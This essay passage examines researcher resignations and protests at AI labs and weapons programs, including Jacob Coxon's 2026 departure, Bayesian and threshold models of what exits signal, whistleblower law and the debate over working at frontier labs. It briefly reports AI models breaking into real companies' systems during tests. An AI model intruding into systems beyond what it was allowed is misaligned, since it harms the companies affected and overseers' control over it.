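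Anthropic's public refusal put pressure on OpenAI by giving its staff and customers a standard for judging the new contract. A simple comparison between Anthropic and its replacement would miss this effect. Whoever replaced Rotblat faced no such pressure, because nobody knew why Rotblat had left.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI tried to support Anthropic by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI kept the contract. In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work, but Google made a deal with the Pentagon.

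Staff had less success than in 2018, even though many of them were asking for narrower limits, probably partly because companies now had much more to lose by refusing. Google gave up a fairly small contract in 2018 and suffered no official punishment. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's refusal may have made OpenAI's terms a little stricter, but it may also have made other companies less willing to refuse, because they will know what happened to Anthropic.

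The courts have given Anthropic only part of what it wanted. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's restrictions by two to one. The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so one ruling did not cancel the other (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). After the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

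### What so few cases can show

The departures of Rotblat, Kapitsa, Teller and Google caused no clearly visible delay, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all such departures caused a visible delay, four randomly chosen cases would still show no delay about 6 percent of the time, and these four were not chosen at random.

These cases are not a random sample, and none has a control group. To know what Google's withdrawal changed, we would need to see how Maven would have developed over the same years, with the same advances in AI, if Google had stayed. The 1946 exodus is the only case here where the loss was large enough to see clearly, but peace and a change in government priorities came at the same time and would have reduced weapons work anyway.

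The record is also biased because historians write about leavers who did something memorable afterwards. In *Retrospective*, his tribute to Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the atomic bomb project on moral grounds, though it would be safer to say the only one known to have done so. Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons for about forty years, and wrote his essay because Holdren, then on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agreed to do him a favour in return. Until then, the official explanation was that he had been worried about his wife. Others may also have left on moral grounds but given different reasons, taken teaching jobs and never mentioned the subject again. If so, the average leaver probably achieved much less outside than Rotblat did.

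The choice of programs may create the opposite bias. The American and Soviet bomb projects are famous because they succeeded, so they are the ones in which departures are least likely to have caused failure. A weapons project that collapsed because its best people left might still be secret, or be recorded only in an old budget.

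## What does a public resignation achieve?

A public resignation can matter even if the program fills the post immediately, because the stated reasons may change what colleagues, voters and lawmakers believe. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there forbade him to explain why, so his colleagues learned nothing from his departure. Researchers who quit AI labs can usually say more about their reasons.

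### Why giving something up is informative

Outsiders can't inspect a secret program, and both its managers and its critics have reasons to exaggerate. A resignation can be more convincing than a statement because the person gives up pay, position and perhaps a career. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an act that others find informative because an insincere person wouldn't give up that much.

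For a public resignation to be evidence of sincere concern, leaving has to cost enough to deter people who aren't concerned, but not so much that it also deters those who are. Suppose that leaving costs $500,000. A researcher who thinks the program is fine but values the publicity from resigning at $100,000 stays. One who would give up $1 million to stop taking part in a possible catastrophe leaves. Both would leave if it cost only $50,000, and both would stay if it cost $2 million, so in either case nobody could tell them apart by what they did.

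An outsider can put a number on what a resignation reveals. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program is dangerous. She also thinks that a well-placed researcher would resign publicly within a year with a probability of 5 percent if it is dangerous and 1 percent if it isn't. The researcher resigns. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the program is dangerous is now

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 ≈ 56%

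Among 1,000 such programs, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. Ten of the dangerous programs and 8 of the safe ones would have a resignation, so 10 of the 18 resignations would come from dangerous programs.

### Large staffs, mixed motives and colleagues who stay

That calculation assumes the outsider had one particular researcher in mind beforehand. Usually she hears only that somebody has resigned, which would probably happen in a large organisation even if the program were safe. If each of *n* researchers resigns independently at the same rates, the chance of at least one resignation is 1 − 0.95^*n* in a dangerous program and 1 − 0.99^*n* in a safe one.

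| Researchers in the program | Chance of danger after hearing that at least one resigned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 20% |

With 500 researchers, the news is almost worthless.

A resignation can even reassure her if she knows how many people stayed. Each researcher has a 95 percent chance of staying in a dangerous program and a 99 percent chance of staying in a safe one, so each one who stays lowers the odds of danger by about 4 percent, and 39 who stay cancel out one resignation. If exactly one researcher in 100 resigns, her estimate of the probability of danger falls to about 2 percent, because she would expect five resignations from a dangerous program.

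The 2 percent figure can't be taken literally because it assumes that all 99 colleagues knew as much as the leaver and were as free to go. Someone whose visa depends on the job would stay in either case, so their staying is not evidence. Colleagues also read the same memos and talk to each other, so the 99 may have formed only a few independent opinions.

Mixed motives weaken the signal too. People leave because they are tired, have fallen out with a manager or want to start a company, and some of them will also mention safety when they resign. If 4 percent of researchers would do this whether or not the program was dangerous, the two rates become 9 and 5 percent, and a resignation raises the estimate only to 31 percent. The problem is smaller when resigning means giving up a lot, because that discourages people with weaker reasons.

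A colleague can also stay and say publicly that the leaver is right. That is much better evidence than staying silently, and it is a large part of why one resignation in September 2026 was unusual.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry.

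His main claim was that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself and said neither was acting responsibly. Nolan reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were trying to get there first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. This reasoning applies the second premise of the case for staying to a whole company.

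He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Leaving still had a real financial cost, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But he gave up less than someone with years of shares to lose, and he kept his stake in OpenAI.

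He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later, and he thought what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped justify going faster.

Some journalists were unimpressed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the researcher offered no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Another reporter she quotes said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Forlini credits him for giving up the shares and suggests that his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak without having to prove everything.

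The endorsements supplied some of what the post lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Benton, who had already left, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

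Under the signalling model, one departure from a company with several thousand employees should hardly have changed anyone's views. But senior people who stayed said they were worried too, so outsiders could no longer take their staying as a sign of confidence.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes critics who think the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits established companies. Coxon lost shares, which is fairly good evidence against this explanation in his case, but not in the case of Hubinger, who hadn't resigned. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, replies that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in them.

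### How much attention it got

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and 173 million by late September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, reached about 1 million views in two days.

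The average for the three resignations is about 60 million, which would badly mislead anyone planning a fourth because two of them got about a tenth of that or less. These are also the resignations people remember.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. By September, polls showed that large majorities opposed new data centres near their homes, and AI models had recently broken into real companies' systems during tests. He also points to availability cascades, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

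It is less clear that the post changed many minds. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, which had already found that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from a week after the resignation, is ten points higher, but polls word the question differently, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion.

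*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) allows a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. At the end of September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

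People probably did start thinking about the subject more. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. A majority that already holds a view but rarely thinks about it puts little pressure on politicians, so the extra attention could matter a good deal even if no opinions changed.

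### What lawmakers and companies did

Lawmakers responded within two days. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from lab staff had received, with responses from politicians who rarely discuss AI regulation. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

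Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that House leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. One senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

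Some of the activity had begun earlier. Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", mentioned a bill he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Thune said in July that he had been working on it for quite a while. Coxon may have made the bill more likely to pass, but he can't have caused it.

The same problem arises with the companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The endorsements came four days after a viral resignation, so the resignation looks like their cause.

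But the idea was already circulating. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. None had to resign to sign it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the signatories, and he repeated his support for a slower pace two days before Coxon's post. The most concrete change in conduct also came before the post. Nolan reports that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, partly because of the concerns behind the July statement. OpenAI had then started training a much more powerful model on August 28.

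A resignation is informative because the person who resigns gives something up. An executive who endorses a slower pace gives up nothing until the company delays a model, so by that standard the September 12 statements reveal little. Benton adds that companies could currently face antitrust lawsuits if they agreed to hold back together, which gives even a sincere executive a reason to wait for the government.

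The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* lists further developments in the autumn: talks between the United States and China, discussions among the companies about auditing each other, and an accord that six companies signed with the White House in October. Attention didn't always produce what safety advocates wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when a bill Anthropic had drafted leaked that month, some advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

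Coxon probably deserves some credit for how quickly all this happened. If he brought forward by three months a law that Congress would have passed anyway, his counterfactual impact is those three months, which could still matter a lot in a year when models improve so quickly.

### The backlash

The attention also mobilised opponents. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling them a doomer cult or tying them to the left. Each line of attack became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry, to political groups it funds or to the White House, though others had no known ties. Johnston openly criticises the campaign and chose which accounts to study, so his data are better evidence of when it happened than of who organised it.

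The government's part in this matters most to researchers in a national program. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". If someone resigns from a state program over safety, officials are therefore likely to question their loyalty as well as their argument. The dispute may also divide along party lines, which would make a bipartisan law harder to pass.

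### Four other departures

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024 reached far fewer people but had a clearer effect on the company's conduct. He left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. The company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

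Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May. Within about a week, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the promise or take their shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, he and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked companies to accept criticism and give staff an anonymous way to report risks.

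His case involved a document with a clause that anyone could read and ask the company to delete. Forlini thought Coxon's case lacked such a document. OpenAI also lost little by giving way. A lab would lose far more by slowing down, and it is hard to find a resignation that has clearly made one do so.

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, a month after Kokotajlo. He had co-led OpenAI's team researching how to control superintelligent systems, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Eleven days after his post, OpenAI announced a new safety committee that included Altman, and Leike said he was joining Anthropic to do similar research.

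Leike moved his safety work to a competitor, which may have been better for the work. Outsiders could reasonably take the move as evidence that he objected to OpenAI rather than to frontier AI. He also gave up less than Coxon, who left the industry, though he probably knew more about how OpenAI treated safety.

Benton and David Robinson left in 2026. Benton wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments. He doubts that politicians will restrain AI while only the companies can see how advanced it is, which is partly why he moved to METR. Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

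In Robinson's job, a less scrupulous successor could do damage without writing anything false. His public resignation partly offsets that risk because it gave readers a reason to look more carefully at the next report. They would not have had that warning if he had left quietly.

### How exits spread

A resignation may also lead to others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of how this works in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to other choices, including whether to leave.

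Suppose each of 100 researchers will resign once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each number. The researcher with threshold 0 resigns first. That is enough for the researcher with threshold 1, and their two resignations are enough for the researcher with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have resigned.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would resign and the other 99 would stay, because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The two groups have almost identical opinions, but an observer would conclude that the original group was in revolt and the second had one eccentric. A manager could produce the same change by persuading that one person to wait, perhaps with a pay rise.

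A small change can also have a large effect when the thresholds are less evenly spaced than in this example. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As he increased their spread, the number of people who ended up acting rose slowly to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 with one more tiny increase.

Nobody knows their colleagues' thresholds, so a researcher can't tell in advance which group they are in. Even a small chance of a full cascade raises the expected number of departures considerably. If there is a 1 percent chance that one resignation leads to all 100 people leaving, and otherwise it leads to no others, the expected number of departures is 1.99, about twice the single departure the leaver would count. People in the middle matter as much as the first, because the cascade stops at 50 if the person with threshold 50 refuses to go.

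Speaking up is much cheaper than quitting and has a lower threshold. That fits what happened in September 2026, when Coxon's post led Hubinger and Marks to endorse him and Benton to explain himself sooner than planned, but didn't empty Anthropic. Coxon had asked other researchers whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to "call for different conditions", and a person can do the latter without resigning. (Whether everyone with serious doubts ought to quit is a separate dispute.)

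### Threatening to leave together

People with high thresholds can act without waiting for a cascade if they commit at the same time. In the altered group, if the first researcher and either of the two people with threshold 2 agreed to act together, all the others would follow.

OpenAI's staff used this kind of leverage in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed. Altman was reinstated within five days, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

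The threat to leave worked much faster than any resignation described here, and nobody who signed had to leave. It was credible because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. It was also so large that the board would have been left with almost no staff, whereas 20 departures would have been a recruiting problem. As the German firms showed, people who leave at the same time are harder to replace than people who leave one by one.

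The letter was less convincing as a signal because signing carried very little risk once most colleagues had signed, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed. The staff also didn't use their power to make AI safer, since the immediate result was a chief executive who was harder for the board to control. A similar threat over safety would need hundreds of people to agree on a demand that might cost them money.

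Researchers who work directly for a government would find collective action even harder. American federal employees can't legally strike, and in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did. They can resign, but no company like Microsoft is waiting to hire everyone on a classified project, and organising a joint threat to leave would be difficult if teams aren't allowed to discuss their work with each other. Staff at a private lab with a government contract are in a better position.

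### Promises of silence

All of these effects depend on the leaver being able to talk. OpenAI's old exit terms barred leavers from criticizing the company or mentioning that the terms existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who said nothing were content or had signed.

Silence can also stop a cascade. Suppose that in Granovetter's first group the person with threshold 5 resigns but tells nobody why. Six people have now left over the program's dangers, but their colleagues know of only five, so the person with threshold 6 stays.

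Companies can no longer rely so easily on terms as broad as OpenAI's, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets and internal documents. This may be one reason Coxon's post was so general. Someone who resigns can safely say that she is frightened, but she has often promised not to disclose the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows some employees to report certain concerns despite such promises. It forbids the developers of the most powerful models from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

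The act has two large gaps for someone considering a public resignation. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on X or interviews with journalists. So it helps information reach officials, who may then do nothing, but doesn't help it reach the public.

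### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

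The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could also be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and a researcher will sometimes break a strict enough rule by giving an evaluator what it needs. Even if Korbak's version is correct, the California act may not have protected him, because METR isn't one of the recipients it names.

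A dismissal is a weaker signal of sincerity than a resignation, because the person didn't choose to give up the job, but it may affect colleagues more. Anyone at OpenAI who was willing to raise a concern with an outside evaluator now has to consider the risk of being fired, whatever the company intended. If that makes even a few people who would have spoken early more reluctant, many others may never learn that colleagues share their concerns.

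### Secrecy in a state program

Someone who leaves classified work can still be prosecuted for disclosing classified information. Under the Espionage Act, unauthorised disclosure of national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018, Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending one document to a news site.

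Even unclassified criticism can be risky. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book.

Intelligence staff can lawfully take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees of defence contractors have some protection when they report dangers to Congress or to investigators. A few well-placed lawmakers may learn more from such reports than 173 million people learned from Coxon. But the lawmakers can't easily tell voters what they heard, and the leaver's former colleagues may never find out that anyone complained.

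Secrecy also makes silence weaker evidence that a program is safe. In the earlier example, 5 percent of researchers would resign publicly if the program were dangerous and 1 percent if it were safe. If classification lets only one in ten of them explain why, those rates fall to 0.5 and 0.1 percent. A public resignation is still five times as likely if the program is dangerous, so it still raises the estimated probability of danger from 20 to 56 percent. But it would take about 400 silent colleagues to offset that increase, compared with 39 before.

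This assumes that secrecy affects safe and dangerous programs equally, but a government may well guard a dangerous one more closely. If it silenced four in five would-be critics in the dangerous program and none in the safe one, public resignations would be equally likely in both, and a resignation would give an outsider no evidence about whether the program was dangerous.

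## Should safety-minded researchers work at frontier AI labs?

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks said publicly that Jacob Coxon was right about the danger, and both stayed at Anthropic. A month later, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the labs to leave. Effective altruists had been arguing for years about whether such people should take these jobs, and both sides have used arguments about replaceability.

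### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In its early years, 80,000 Hours used replaceability mainly to argue for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If one person turns down a job in finance, somebody else will probably take it, but the replacement is very unlikely to give away 30 percent of their income. So the donations depend on who takes the job, while most of the harm it does would happen anyway.

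The replaceability argument can seem to justify almost any morally doubtful job. Most such jobs offer some side benefit, such as skills or influence, and if the harm would happen anyway, even a small benefit is a reason to take the job. 80,000 Hours rejected this reasoning in its 2015 correction. It also rejected the opposite mistake of dismissing a job at an excellent charity because someone else would have done the same good. It worried that it had discouraged people from taking such jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

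According to the correction, most people wrongly judged careers by their visible results, but a full account of what would happen otherwise was hard to explain. The simple version of replaceability was better in theory than judging by visible results, but sometimes misleading in practice. By 2015 the organisation thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

Its new advice was to research the particular job, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. Someone who can't do that should consider whether the organisation's work is valuable and whether they would be unusually good at it. If both are true, they are probably hard to replace. A researcher who is thinking of resigning could ask a manager what the organisation would do without them, though the manager would have an incentive to say a successor was ready.

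Two years later, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considered, among other cases, someone who joins a lab developing dangerous biotechnology in order to blow the whistle if necessary. MacAskill, a co-author, concluded that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when its benefits seem greater than the harm. Every career does some harm, so the amount and kind matter a lot.

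In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles at these labs could reduce the risk from AI, even if a lab could cause a catastrophe. It said labs were also among the best places to build a career in the field, but warned that the work could do substantial harm in some cases and that readers should probably avoid some roles.

The warnings have become stronger since. A later version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, said that some roles might be "very harmful for some people". The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says "extremely harmful", though it still calls a lab job the best option for some readers. It advises them to keep watching the role and the company, and to be willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful.

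Capabilities work has always been the most doubtful type of role. 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it, and published 11 answers in *Anonymous advice*, warning that some might contradict its own view. Safety research is easier to defend, but many lab jobs are neither safety research nor capabilities work. Critics complained that the 80,000 Hours job board called its vacancies handpicked while listing IT support and product management at the labs. 80,000 Hours took down one software engineering post that had come to look like capabilities work and kept most of the others.

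Support jobs are hard to classify as good or bad. Someone who maintains a lab's computers helps with everything the lab does but is probably easy to replace, so leaving would do the lab little harm. Staying would give them few chances to make the lab safer, because they have almost no say in its work. Another critic noted that some people defended these listings by arguing that good people could improve a company from inside. The job adverts didn't mention this plan, so an applicant who had never heard of it would just help the company with whatever it was already doing. Changes to the board in 2023 mostly satisfied this critic.

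### What safety work does for a lab

People who advise against lab jobs extend the objection to safety research itself. A lab can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions, so research that makes models behave well also helps the lab release them. The standard example is the human-feedback method that made chatbots useful. Tests for dangerous abilities can also give engineers a score to improve, and research into how a network works internally can suggest ways to make it more efficient.

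Suppose, for illustration, that each new model carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. A safety team reduces this to 1.5 percent, which makes the lab confident enough to release two models in the time it would have taken to release one. The risk over that period rises from 2 percent to almost 3. If the lab would have released two models anyway, the same work reduces the risk from almost 4 percent to almost 3. So the value of a safety team depends partly on whether safety problems were delaying releases, which someone inside the lab can judge better than an outsider.

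Safety staff also lend a company their reputation. A lab known for careful research can recruit idealistic engineers more easily and has a better answer to politicians who want stricter rules. This reputation is harder to replace than technical work. Another competent engineer may be able to run a well-known researcher's experiments, but he can't give the company her reputation. The most respected safety researchers may therefore do the most good inside a lab while also doing the most to make it look trustworthy.

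Working at a lab can also affect a researcher's judgement. Bengio writes in an open letter that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would deal with it in time. He spent most of those years at a university, so people can reason like this without working at a lab, though a lab's pay and equity presumably make it easier.

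Critics also doubt that a new employee would be much use as a whistleblower. Labs can keep their most sensitive plans to senior staff, and an employee who speaks out once may permanently lose access to important information, even if the law stops the company from firing them. That risk gives employees a reason to wait for conclusive evidence, but the danger may never become obvious at any single moment, and evidence that alarms a specialist may seem minor to a voter.

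In reply to such critics, some effective altruists have defended even powerless safety jobs. They argue that capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who was worried. Safety staff can also leave a written record of their objections, which investigators could use after an accident, and they will already be in place if the company's politics change. One critic answered that these benefits depend on whether safety staff ever resist in practice. Hubinger and Marks spoke out, which is some evidence that safety staff do resist, but they did so only after a colleague had resigned, so their case doesn't show that people who stay would speak up on their own.

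### Who takes the alignment job if you don't?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of the alignment research at labs is prosaic alignment, which uses today's models and training methods, and people disagree about whether it will help with much more powerful systems. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that this disagreement should matter to independent researchers but not to someone deciding whether to take a lab job, because plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. On this argument, if an applicant who worries about extinction turns the job down, an equally good engineer who doesn't care about that risk will take it.

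A commenter called RationalElf replied that these premises favour working outside the labs. If equally good people will fill the lab posts, worried researchers are free to take jobs that only worried people are suited to. METR and the advocacy group Encode are short of suitable staff, and RationalElf thinks each person there probably reduces the risk of extinction by more than a typical member of a lab's alignment team. RationalElf also doubted the premises, because alignment posts at top labs sometimes stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates.

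Halberstadt answered that the successor would be just as talented but have different aims. The employer wants research that gets the current model released, and someone without strong views will do it. A person worried about extinction will push for work that might still apply to superintelligence.

Suppose a worried researcher would spend half her time on lasting research and half on patching the current model, while her replacement would spend 20 percent on lasting research and 80 percent on patches. The table shows how many years of each kind of work the lab would get per year of the job.

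| | Lasting research | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She declines, 90% chance of a replacement | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| She declines, 50% chance of a replacement | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If patching mostly helps the lab go faster, declining at a 90 percent chance of replacement is bad in both respects, because the lab does less lasting research and more patching. At 50 percent she faces a trade-off, because the lab does less of both. The trade-off exists only below a 62.5 percent chance of replacement, so the commenter's observation about empty posts could change the answer.

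The table leaves out what she does instead. Halberstadt meant his advice for people like himself, whose alternative is ordinary software engineering, and he agrees that anyone with a better safety job should keep it. That removes most of his disagreement with RationalElf. It also makes his advice a poor guide for experienced safety researchers, who are most likely to have an offer from METR.

He admits in a footnote that the same reasoning seems to justify working on capabilities, which he considers a mistake. He has no clean answer, but suggests that replaceability can decide a borderline case like prosaic alignment, while capabilities work is plainly bad. That is sensible, but it means the argument rests mostly on a prior judgement about how harmful the job is, rather than on replaceability.

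Halberstadt also advises people to announce their limits before they start, so that friends can hold them to account. He thinks a resignation will influence the employer and the public far more than a refusal to apply, because nobody hears about a job someone didn't take. 80,000 Hours currently gives similar advice about being willing to leave. In both cases, the argument for working at a lab depends on whether the person would really leave.

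### Bengio's alternative

Bengio asks those who stay, without condemning them, to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

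Bengio therefore offers his non-profit, LawZero, as an alternative for the researchers he is addressing. It has no shareholders to satisfy, and he says it lacks time and people like them.

Bengio's offer to recruit researchers to LawZero changes the counterfactual in two ways. If LawZero would otherwise struggle to hire, a researcher who moves there adds more than one who joins a lab with many applicants. And if LawZero's approach works, companies could use it, which would matter even if the race continued. Bengio has an obvious interest in recruiting, but his offer also answers a common complaint that people who tell others to quit don't suggest what to do next.

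LawZero can't hire everyone, though. At what Anthropic spends per worker, the $200 million from Canada and Germany would employ roughly 155 people for one year, with nothing left for computing. LawZero presumably pays much less and expects to raise billions more, but if hundreds of safety researchers left the labs in the same month, many would have to find other work, so the hundredth person to leave might do less good outside than the first.

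### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with effective altruists, thought the demand to quit had gone too far. His essay *Against SURA* (2026) called it SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA's supporters want companies, employees and countries that take alignment seriously to stop, whatever their rivals do. They think employees should quit even if they work on alignment and even if their company is better than its competitors. Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

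That last part doesn't fit Bengio very well, since he has a plan and is raising money for it. But he does ask people to leave without waiting for rivals to do the same, which Alexander thinks could backfire.

Alexander divides the possible futures into two. Under Plan A, the world agrees to pause AI development. Plan C covers everything else, and in it the outcome depends on which companies are ahead and how they behave. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out how Plan C is meant to work:

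1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and extend their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree a pause among themselves.
3. They spend that time making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts that it will happen, so he thinks many of the futures in which things go well involve Plan C. If the most worried people leave the most careful companies, those companies may lose their lead or have no one left who insists on stopping at step 2. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also thinks that SURA makes a global pause less likely.

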